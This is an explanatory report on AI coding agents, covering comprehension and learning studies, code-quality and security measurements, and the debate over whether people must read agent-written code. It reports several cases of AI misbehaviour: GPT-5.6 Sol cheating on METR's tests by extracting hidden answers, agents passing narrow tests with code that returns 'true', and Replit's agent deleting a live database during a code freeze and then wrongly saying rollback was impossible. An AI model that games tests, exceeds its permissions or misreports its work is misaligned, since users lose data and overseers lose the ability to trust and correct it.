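Within the agent group, comprehension varied with how students used the agent. In 79 per cent of prompts, students copied the task's requirements directly. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65 per cent on the questions. The nine students who wrote prompts naming particular parts of the code averaged 74 per cent.

In the paper's figures, the lowest average comprehension, just under 64 per cent, belongs to six students who asked the agent to explain the project, although the paper describes copying as the strategy with the lowest comprehension. The explanations seem unlikely to have lowered comprehension, since students who were already confused probably had more reason to ask for them.

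Reviewing habits followed a similar pattern. Six students sometimes sent a new prompt without accepting or rejecting the previous edits, so the tool accepted those edits automatically. They averaged 62 per cent on the questions, while seven students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78 per cent. The seven had also scored higher on the background quiz, with 71 per cent against 60 per cent. Both patterns remain when the researchers control for that quiz, but students who can already follow the code are more likely to name parts of it in a prompt, inspect each file and answer questions about it afterwards. Researchers could test the effect of auto-accept by switching it off for a randomly chosen half of the students.

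Students may also review code less carefully than people whose jobs depend on the result. The professionals Huang and colleagues observed mostly checked every change when they knew the task. Of the 27 students who used the agent, 20 clicked "Accept All" at least once.

The comparison group also used AI, a chatbot that made people think for themselves, which ordinary chatbots do not. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how using an agent differs from coding by hand or from using a chatbot that writes whole programs on request. Chatbot users also spent longer on less code, averaging 83 lines in the main file against 125 for agent users. Some of the chatbot users' advantage may come from the extra time, and agent users might have narrowed the gap if they had used the time they saved to read the code.

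GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer agent could change the result in either direction. It would need fewer corrections, so users would have less reason to look at the code, but it might also write code that is easier to follow. The game is also tiny, and nobody in the experiment had to fit new code into a large system or maintain it for a year.

### Learning a new library with AI

Understanding one's own code is different from programming skill. The developer at the web shop understands her page if she knows that her reset links expire after an hour and which file enforces this. If she could design a safe single-use link for any website, she has a skill she can use in her next job. A skilled developer who no longer knows how the page works can catch up by reading its code for an afternoon, but a developer who never learned how such links work will have trouble even after reading it.

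For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python every week for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant beside the editor, and it could see their code and write a correct solution on request. According to Engineer's Codex, the assistant was GPT-4o, and the other half had only web search and documentation.

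All participants built two features with the Trio library. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* describes the first as a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Participants then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as they could.

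Participants with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). The AI group therefore scored about a quarter lower, although Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports the 17-percentage-point difference as "17% lower". The gap was widest on debugging. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and the researchers suspect that they learned from doing so.

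AI saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Anthropic also reports six ways in which people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | Below 40% |
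| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 65% or higher |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or higher |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or higher |

The people who asked only about concepts were also the second fastest, behind those who delegated everything. Their approach may not be why they did well, because participants chose how to use the assistant, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. The keenest learners may have asked the best questions. Only five people in the table asked for explanations of generated code, and they did well, whereas the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent for explanations did badly. These groups are too small to show whether asking for explanations helps.

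In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a blog post published two days after the paper, Goedecke questioned many readers' claim that the paper proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The paper's results do not support "slower". They do not show "dumber" either, because learning less about one library in a single session is not the same as losing an existing ability. The quiz also came right after the work, so it did not measure how much either group would remember a month later.

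Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little commercial reason to want this result. The assistant in the experiment was not an agent, and Anthropic expects agents to have a stronger effect on learning. That is plausible, because an agent's user has even less need to handle the code, but the experiment did not test it.

Research outside programming suggests that AI can also help people learn. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people did worse once they lost the assistant, especially if they had asked it for solutions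 rather than hints. Participants in these trials also chose what to ask for.

### Finding faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest to repeating the first experiment with a wider range of people. Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chat tool, and read the description of a third task without attempting it. The researchers then planted faults in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

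All participants' code had to pass the researchers' tests before they could move on. This avoids the game experiment's problem of unequal starting versions.

| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
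| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

AI saved people about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds when they later looked for faults, but the share of faults they missed rose from 11.5 to 20 per cent. The difference between handwritten and AI-produced code is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043 for the time taken per fault), while the difference between AI-produced and unseen code is much clearer. So people who had prompted for code, checked it and got it working understood a good deal of it.

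Memory explains some of the advantage of writing by hand. Participants said they had spotted 59 per cent of the faults they found in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent of those they found in the AI-produced code. Memories of code fade, so the gap might be smaller a few months later, though nobody tested that.

In an exploratory analysis, Oertel and colleagues found that participants who kept more of the AI's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault. The students showed the same pattern, and the same doubts about cause apply. Participants ran the test suite about as often with AI as without, so they did not make up for weaker understanding with extra testing. One participant described his check of the generated code as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

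Each task required only one function, and the chat tool used a fairly small model on the researchers' own computer. Experiments with agents and experienced developers provide less evidence about comprehension. Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, compared GitHub Copilot's agent with its question-and-answer mode among 24 developers working on an existing project, but did not measure how well they understood the code. The agent cut task time by 62 per cent without significantly improving correctness, and developers shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising.

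Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, measured developers' understanding, but without a comparison group. They gave ten experienced developers GitHub Copilot and an unfamiliar project, then graded each developer's explanation against the code they had submitted. They separately graded each developer's account of how they had worked, because someone can describe a sensible process without knowing what code it produced. For eight of the ten, the quality of the work matched the quality of the explanation. One developer passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and another explained it well but passed few tests. The types of user who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves.

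Oertel and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. In one, with 15 participants, Copilot improved performance but not comprehension. The other, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Studies this small can easily miss a substantial effect. No experiment discussed here has randomly assigned professionals to work with or without a current agent and then tested what they knew about the code.

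### Remedies

Warning people that they will be questioned may help. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on handing part of a task to an external aid. People who used the aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost disappeared when they knew about the test and had to use the aid anyway. Participants in the game experiment got no such warning. However, Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about their quiz and still scored lower with AI, perhaps because they were also in a hurry.

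A different approach is to change the tool. In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should restore the informal learning developers used to get from solving problems themselves. Claude Code already has modes meant to encourage learning, but none of these experiments tested them. In a study of 16 people by Chou and colleagues, developers paid more attention to how a project's parts fit together when the interface showed the project as a graph. This may be useful to someone supervising an agent, but it changes what people understand and may not increase how much they understand.

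Balepur and colleagues propose that agents write simpler code and, when people paste in requirements, nudge them to rewrite their prompts. Students whose main file had fewer lines and fewer comments scored higher, but this is another correlation. An easier remedy to test would be to have agent users read the code in the time they saved, then answer the same 12 questions.

### What this means for a reviewer

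A reviewer who didn't write the code is most like the participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment who hadn't seen the code before, who missed a third of the faults. An author who writes the code by hand knows it, so she catches some of the faults the reviewer misses. The table applies the experiment's miss rates to different combinations of readers, assuming that each person's misses are independent.

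| Who looks for faults | Faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| An author who wrote the code by hand, and a reviewer | About 4% |
| An author who produced it with AI, and a reviewer | About 7% |
| Two people who have never seen the code | About 11% |
| One person who has never seen the code | About 33% |

The last two rows resemble work by an asynchronous agent, where the developer who assigned the task may first open the code when it is finished. The percentages are only illustrative, and their ranking is more trustworthy than their exact values. People tend to overlook the same difficult faults, which would raise all the figures for two readers. Reviewers at work can run the program and often know the surrounding system, but nobody tells them in advance that the code contains faults.

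Working code is also weaker evidence that its author understands it when an agent helped write it. In the game experiment, students with weak backgrounds who had the agent submitted games as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood them less well. At the web shop, the reviewer can no longer take a reset page that passes its tests as a sign that the developer knows how it works. He could ask her what a particular function is for, since agent users did much worse on questions of that kind. If she has to ask the agent, he should read that part more carefully.

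## Defect measurements and incident reports

Developers could understand agent-written code less well even if the code were no worse. Researchers assess code quality by counting faults, or signs that often accompany faults, and companies sometimes publicly explain how an agent caused damage. Open-source projects that adopt agents end up with more complex code and probably more warnings, and agents often leave security flaws in working code. None of the studies below recorded how much of the code developers saw, so they provide no evidence linking defects to what an interface displayed.

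### Six measures of quality

| Measure | Example at the web shop | What it stands in for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | A scanner flags a possible error in the email code | Faults, and the work of checking for them | Some warnings are false alarms |
| Cognitive complexity | Five nested conditions decide whether a link is valid | How hard the code is to understand | Its designers had human-written code in mind |
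| Later rewriting | Someone replaces half the reset page within three weeks | Code that wasn't right the first time | Customers may simply have wanted something new |
| Reverts | The team undoes the change the day after release | Changes bad enough to withdraw | Misses faults that people fix in other ways |
| Security tests | A test checks whether the page reveals who has an account | Flaws an attacker could use | Finds only the flaws it looks for |
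| Production failures | Nobody can sign in for an hour | Harm to customers | Companies choose what to publish |

Static analysis programs inspect code without running it. They can also calculate cognitive complexity, a score that rises with each condition or loop, and rises more when one is inside another. Neither static analysis nor this score depends on anyone noticing a problem, whereas reverts do. Revert counts can also mislead when the number of pull requests changes. At the customer-support company that set out to double its output, the number of reverts rose, but they became a smaller share of pull requests.

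### Warnings and complexity in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found 806 open-source projects whose files showed they had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had similar activity and the same main language but never adopted it. Every month until August 2025, they measured each project's code with SonarQube, a static-analysis program. They used the projects without Cursor to predict how each adopter would otherwise have developed, and treated the difference as Cursor's effect.

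Agarwal and colleagues used the same method to measure code quality in projects that had adopted agents, most of them in spring and summer 2025. The table gives average changes after adoption, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Cursor (806 projects) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (401) | Agents, AI editor already in use (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
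| Warnings | +30% (+18 to +44) | +18% (+7 to +29) | +19% (−5 to +49) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% (+27 to +57) | +35% (+20 to +51) | +43% (+14 to +79) |
| Duplicated lines | +7% (−2 to +17) | +8% (−1 to +18) | −1% (−11 to +11) |

In the Cursor projects, warnings and complexity were still higher six months after adoption, although the increase in output had faded after two months. In the projects that had not previously used an AI editor, complexity was 21 per cent above the expected level in the month of the first agent pull request and about 49 per cent above it five months later.

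A project with more code will usually have more warnings and more complexity in total, even if no individual line is worse. He and colleagues used a second statistical model to estimate how size, output and quality affect one another from month to month. In that model, growth in the amount of code accounted for most of the increase in warnings and complexity. Cursor had no significant further effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 per cent higher than in projects developing in a similar way. The main estimates also adjust for lines of code, so the 30 per cent figure for warnings evidently depends on the method of adjustment. The finding on complexity is more secure because it appears in both models.

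The same model suggests that complexity slows later work. The paper reports that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds the following month by 64.5 per cent, and that doubling its warnings cuts them by 50.3 per cent. Both figures seem to come from a sign error. The coefficients are −0.718 and −0.588 on logarithmic scales, which give

1 − 2^(−0.718) ≈ 39% and 1 − 2^(−0.588) ≈ 33%

Those are still large effects. But complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel Cursor's initial gain, so rising complexity can't be the only reason the gain faded. He et al. think many developers also grew frustrated with the tool and used it less.

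In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity rose by 43 per cent even though they added slightly fewer lines than expected, so extra code can't explain the increase. But complexity was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request. Something else was probably changing in these projects, and there were only 73 projects for comparison, so they are weak evidence about agents. Their code also had 22 per cent more comment lines relative to its size, which may make it slightly easier to read.

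These findings suggest that reviewers have a harder job, because they face more code and the code is harder to follow. They don't show that the programs failed more often. Both studies also cover tools from before Opus 4.5, and open-source projects may check changes less systematically than companies do.

### Rewriting within three weeks

A team that has to replace much of an agent's code soon after merging it has gained less than a count of pull requests implies. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, opened by people or by one of five agents. From the merged ones, they sampled 1,560 commits for each agent and 1,560 by people. For each commit they calculated three rates after three days, one week and three weeks:

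- Survival is the share of the added lines that nobody has since altered or removed.
- Churn is the share of changed lines in the same files that later commits added or modified.
- Deletion is the share of changed lines that later commits removed.

After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every line they added. The share was lower for all five agents at all three points in time. Agents' commits also had higher churn and slightly higher deletion, and most of the reworking happened in the first few days.

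These differences are statistically clear but small. On survival, Cliff's delta ranges from −0.05 to −0.14, where 0 would mean no difference.

The size of the changes could explain some of the gap. The median pull request changed about 60 lines when a person opened it and 376 when Claude Code did. If every line had a 1 per cent chance of being altered within three weeks, whoever wrote it, a 60-line change would survive intact 55 per cent of the time and a 376-line change only 2 per cent. Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's but averaged 1.3 commits each, against 4.9 for people, so Codex probably also changed more lines per commit.

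Popescu and colleagues did not determine why anyone rewrote the code. A developer might be fixing a fault, reformatting a file or adding a feature. Agents also worked more often in projects with no stars, many of them probably personal projects whose owners were still deciding what to build. The researchers sampled across levels of popularity to reduce this problem, but a young project can change quickly whether a person or an agent writes the code.

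### Security flaws in code that works

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the year's most thorough security test of agents. They took 150 real flaws in software projects, removed the code around each one and asked agents to write it again. For each flaw, agents had three separate tasks: to write a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests then checked that the program worked, and another attacked it.

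The six agents produced working code in 74 to 91 per cent of the 450 tasks. Their code was both working and secure in only 16 to 25 per cent, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. For four of the agents, the researchers repeated all the tasks with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
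| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89% | 22% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 21% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74% | 18% | 19% |

A single sentence therefore made a large difference for three of the four agents, while barely reducing how often the code worked. Those agents could evidently write safer code than they did by default. But more than half of the tasks still ended without code that was both working and secure.

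In one of the failures, Kimi K3 had to write code that imports an archive of YAML files, a common format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines, compiled them, and tested them with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed to withstand any of the four attacks. The agent had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program should create, so a hostile file can make the program do things its owner never intended. Two other agents used the library's safe loader and passed everything. A reviewer who knew the library could have spotted the problem in one line of the diff, but someone who relied on the functional tests would have had no reason to look.

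The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is a check next to the code that needs it. They did worst when the defence was an unwritten rule, such as which information to withhold. On flaws that exposed information, such as the "no such account" message, one attempt in 144 produced code that was both working and secure. Wu and colleagues found that the reminder hardly helped with these flaws.

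The researchers chose places where a serious flaw is known to be possible, and favoured difficult ones. Most code isn't like that, so the finding that three-quarters of the agents' code was insecure can't be applied to agent-written code in general. The study also had no comparison group of human programmers, and the original code in all 150 cases would fail the attack, because that is how the cases were found. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tasks and was also tested. The model finished in the middle of the field, so it doesn't seem to have had much of an advantage.

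Some of the evidence on whether newer models write safer code comes from Veracode, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells software security testing. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56 per cent on its security tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 new models, at 68 per cent. The average began at 55 per cent, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), but it combines strong and weak models, so it can stay flat while the models that developers mostly use improve. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and measures the gap between the share of code that works and the share that is also secure. That gap can persist even when security improves, because the share of code that works may grow almost as fast.

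### Flaws copied from existing code

Agents read a project before they change it and can copy its faults. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project. In each of 20 cases from five widely used C and C++ projects, they removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version but not in the other.

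All five agents wrote secure code less often when similar existing code was insecure, by 35 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure code fell from 91 to 42 per cent. The agents also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the weakness is not limited to old models. A separate set of 96 web tasks placed the agents' work alongside neighbouring programs that they did not need to use. Compared with having no neighbouring programs, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs the agents wrote by only 3 points, while secure ones raised it by 4. Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the harm in some cases but did not reliably remove it.

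If the agent at the web shop models the reset page on the customers' sign-in page, the new page will probably hide whether an address has an account. If the agent works from an old staff page that reveals this, it may well copy the flaw. The developer might catch this from the file names, but only if she knew the staff page had a problem.

Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to check their own flawed code for bugs. The agents identified the flaw in about 70 per cent of cases, which suggests that a separate review step is worthwhile even when the same model does it. But the researchers ran this check only on code that had the flaw, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents would report bugs in sound code.

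### Passing the tests without doing the task

The YAML import was unsafe even though it followed the instructions. An agent can also pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June while evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

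METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected this more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends enormously on how METR scores these attempts:

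| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary work. The count includes only cheating that METR detected. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, which METR says was to check for confidential information.

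The tests could not have revealed any of this, because an automatic test records the same pass whether the model solved the problem or found the answer. Someone has to check how the model reached its answer, and the final code may not be enough for that. A reader can see in the diff if an agent wrote code that works only for the tested example. But if the agent copied a correct answer from a hidden file, the diff may look good, and only the commands it ran would show the copying.

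Security experts working with Wu and colleagues found that many of the existing tests for their cases searched the text of the code for particular words instead of running the program. A solution could sometimes pass by accident because it included the right comment. The experts rewrote all the tests, then checked that a flawed program with the correct lines pasted in as comments would fail.

At the web shop, the agent must pass a test that checks that yesterday's password reset link no longer works. It could make links expire, reject only the link used in the test, or edit the test. The test would pass in all three cases. Because agents often write the tests as well as the code, a reviewer with little time may do better to read the tests first.

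### Replit, July 2025

The most serious damage in public reports comes mainly from commands that agents ran, rather than code they wrote. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building a program with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software in a web browser. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing should change, but according to Tom's Hardware, the agent deleted the live database.

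SFist (2025) describes screenshots from Lemkin in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The reports do not suggest that he saw or approved this change. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it.

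Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating each customer's live database from its development database, improved its rollback system, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Reading the program's code would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could delete the data without changing the code. Lemkin's two instructions were only text in a prompt, and the agent could still act against them. Replit now separates the databases, which protects the data whether or not the agent follows instructions.

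### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon has not published its internal report.

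Amazon disputes much of this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it describes a brief interruption to one service, a tool that helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions. It also calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false." Amazon attributes the interruption to a user's error in configuring access, and GeekWire quotes it as saying that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand.

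The two explanations are compatible. A misconfigured role can give an agent too much access, and the agent can then do something drastic that a careful engineer with the same access would have avoided. Amazon's statement covers only the misconfigured role, not why anything needed deleting.

It is also unclear whether an engineer approved the deletion or Kiro's settings allowed it without a prompt. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that users decide which actions it may take. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits this failure better than a second review of the code would.

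### Which safeguard fits which failure

| Failure | Could reading the diff reveal it? | What else could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The YAML import uses an unsafe loader | Yes, to a reader who knows the library | A security test, or a request for secure code |
| The agent makes the reset page pass by editing a test | Yes, if the reader looks at the tests | Tests that the agent cannot change |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | No | Separate databases, limited permissions |
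| Kiro reportedly deletes an environment | Probably not, if it acted directly on the live system | Narrower access, approval of that action |

Code review can't stop a harmful command, because the agent runs the command before anyone reviews the code. Approval prompts appear before the command runs, but most testers in the experiment with Claude Code let a dangerous command through when one appeared. Limits on what the agent can access don't depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to set them up correctly. Amazon says its incident happened because they were set up incorrectly.

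Neither incident shows how often agents cause damage. Journalists report unusual cases, Lemkin posted publicly about his, and AWS's interruption became news because people inside the company spoke to a newspaper. Many smaller accidents probably go unreported, as do accidental deletions that engineers make by hand. To estimate a rate, someone would need to count the agent sessions with access to live systems and the failures among them. Comparing that rate with the human one would require the same counts for people doing similar work.

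## The argument over whether a person must read the code

Agents have given developers more code to read, and most developers know this code less well than code they wrote themselves. Some conclude that people should stop reading code, some would read only the risky changes, and some want a person to read everything.

### The case for reading none of it

In July 2025, three people at StrongDM, a security software company, formed a team that would write no code by hand. Its rules also include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, explains the reasoning in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. When agents worked on a program for a long time, their mistakes used to accumulate until the program collapsed. With a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024, he saw long runs begin to "compound correctness rather than error". If more work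 by agents tends to remove faults, a person who checks every change mainly slows them down. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system that builds it.

McCarthy's team tests its software with scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do, from start to finish. He doesn't rely on ordinary tests because the team's agents soon learned to pass narrow ones with code that always returned "true". He also warns that a test kept in the codebase "can be lazily rewritten to match the code", so the team often stores its scenarios elsewhere. A language model judges the results, and the team calculates what share of the runs would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira.

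In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but effective. He visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, though security software was the kind of software he least expected anyone to build this way. He also objects to the cost, because McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month. McCarthy publishes no defect figures, so outsiders can't judge how well the method works.

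### The case for reading by risk

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his advice from two years earlier to review every line of AI-generated code. He now thinks that "every change still needs a person who owns the decision to ship it", but that this person can leave some of the checking to AI. He argues that how soon a team can stop reading most of its code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani acknowledges that he helps build a coding tool.

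In an earlier essay, *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that three things should determine how closely people review a change: how much damage a fault could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A system that handles customers' money for ten years needs much more review than a prototype that its only developer may throw away next week.

In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou says he hasn't read a whole diff line by line for weeks. Several AI reviewers look for problems in each of his pull requests, each covering a different area, such as security or databases. He then checks whether the change fits what people at his company know but never wrote down, for example that a customer left because of an earlier version of the same feature. He admits that the reviewers "share a base model, so they share blind spots", and that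 he can't prove they find more than he would alone. His safeguards are his own check and a set of automated tests that he wrote and read himself.

Reading code according to its risk requires someone to decide which changes can go unread. Merges without any review rose by 31.3 per cent as teams adopted AI more heavily, according to figures Osmani cites from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. He thinks this happened because reviewers fell behind, not because anyone decided to skip review.

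### The case for reading everything

The best recent argument for reading the code concerns Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, which agents translated into another programming language in May 2026. Liu (2026) imagines an engineer facing a strange fault six months later in a system that nobody has ever fully understood. Liu writes that such a system may have no more bugs than any other, but "when bugs do appear, no one knows why".

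One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so was reluctant to let an agent take it over. Newman and colleagues also report that guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a responsible person.

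Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation is not prepared for this.

### Why an agent is not a compiler

One argument for leaving agents' code unread is that programmers already rely on compilers to translate their programs into processor instructions that hardly anyone reads. If they trust a compiler to write those instructions, perhaps they can trust an agent to write the program.

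But a compiler starts from a complete description of the program. The rules of the programming language define what each statement means, and the compiler has to preserve that meaning. Compilers have bugs, but each bug breaks a written rule, and one fix corrects it for everyone.

The web shop's request for a password-reset page contains no rule for unknown email addresses, so the agent has to choose how the page handles them. A page that reveals who has an account fulfils the request as well as one that doesn't. The request alone, unlike the source code of a compiled program, is therefore not enough for a reader to find out what the software does.

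Osmani says another difference is that engineers could certify older code generators, while an agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. The details missing from the request matter more, though, because even an agent that wrote the same page every time would have to fill them in, and it could reveal the shop's customers each time.

A team could close the gaps with a longer specification. Willison describes Attractor, a coding agent that StrongDM published as three documents without any code, for other people's agents to build. A specification that settled every choice of this kind would have to be very detailed, and somebody would need to read it as carefully as a program. It might still be much shorter than the code, which would save some of the reading.

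### Faults that several checks miss

Tests check only what someone thought to test. StrongDM's hidden scenarios make it harder for an agent to cheat, but they don't solve this problem. Suppose a simulated customer at the web shop mistypes her address and the page replies "no such account". She would probably be satisfied, because the message tells her what went wrong, and the page's score would improve. But the message also lets a stranger find out which addresses have accounts, and the score wouldn't reflect that flaw until somebody wrote a scenario for it.

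Human reviewers miss faults too. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment missed a third of the faults in code they had never seen. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis which found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. He takes this as evidence that most of those bugs got past careful people. But the analysis doesn't show whether people or the AI reviewer review better, because it covers only bugs that escaped the existing checks. People may have stopped many others that the AI reviewer would have missed.

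A second check adds less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, 100 of them are faulty, and tests catch 60 of those. That leaves 40 for a second check to catch.

| | The AI reviewer catches half of what the tests missed | The AI reviewer misses exactly what the tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the tests | 60 | 60 |
| Caught only by the AI reviewer | 20 | 0 |
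| Escape | 20 (2% of all changes) | 40 (4% of all changes) |

In the last column, the AI reviewer would find 60 of the 100 faulty changes if it worked alone. A team that measured it that way would think it a good reviewer, although it finds no faults that the tests miss. The team would learn more by planting faults that pass the tests and counting how many the reviewer finds. The tests and the reviewer are especially likely to catch the same faults when one model writes the code, the tests and the review. People also miss faults, but probably different ones from the model.

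The same figures help decide when a person should read a change. Let *p* be the chance that it still contains a fault, *d* the chance that the reader finds it, *L* the damage it would do and *c* the cost of reading. Looking for faults is worth the time if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If *p* is 2 per cent, a reader finds two-thirds of faults, and reading each change takes £50 of her time, then reading is worth the money when a fault would cost more than £3,750. If the AI reviewer misses the same faults as the tests, *p* doubles and the threshold falls to £1,875. A badly aligned button would cost far less than either amount, while a leak of customers' addresses would probably cost more than both.

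This supports reading code according to its risk, with two reservations. Someone has to estimate *L* before reading the code, and LeadDev's survey suggests that reviewers often can't. The formula also counts only the faults found and leaves out what the reader learns, which may matter only months later, in another part of the program.

### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate all 535,496 lines, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased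 Anthropic model, so he and the company both had a reason to present the project as a success.

If someone can read 400 lines an hour, which is only an assumption, reading the program once takes

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours

Reading that many lines would take one person more than 33 weeks of full-time work, or three engineers about 11 weeks. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. They could therefore have used agents, read all the code, and still finished much sooner, but the reading would have taken seven times as long as the agents' translation.

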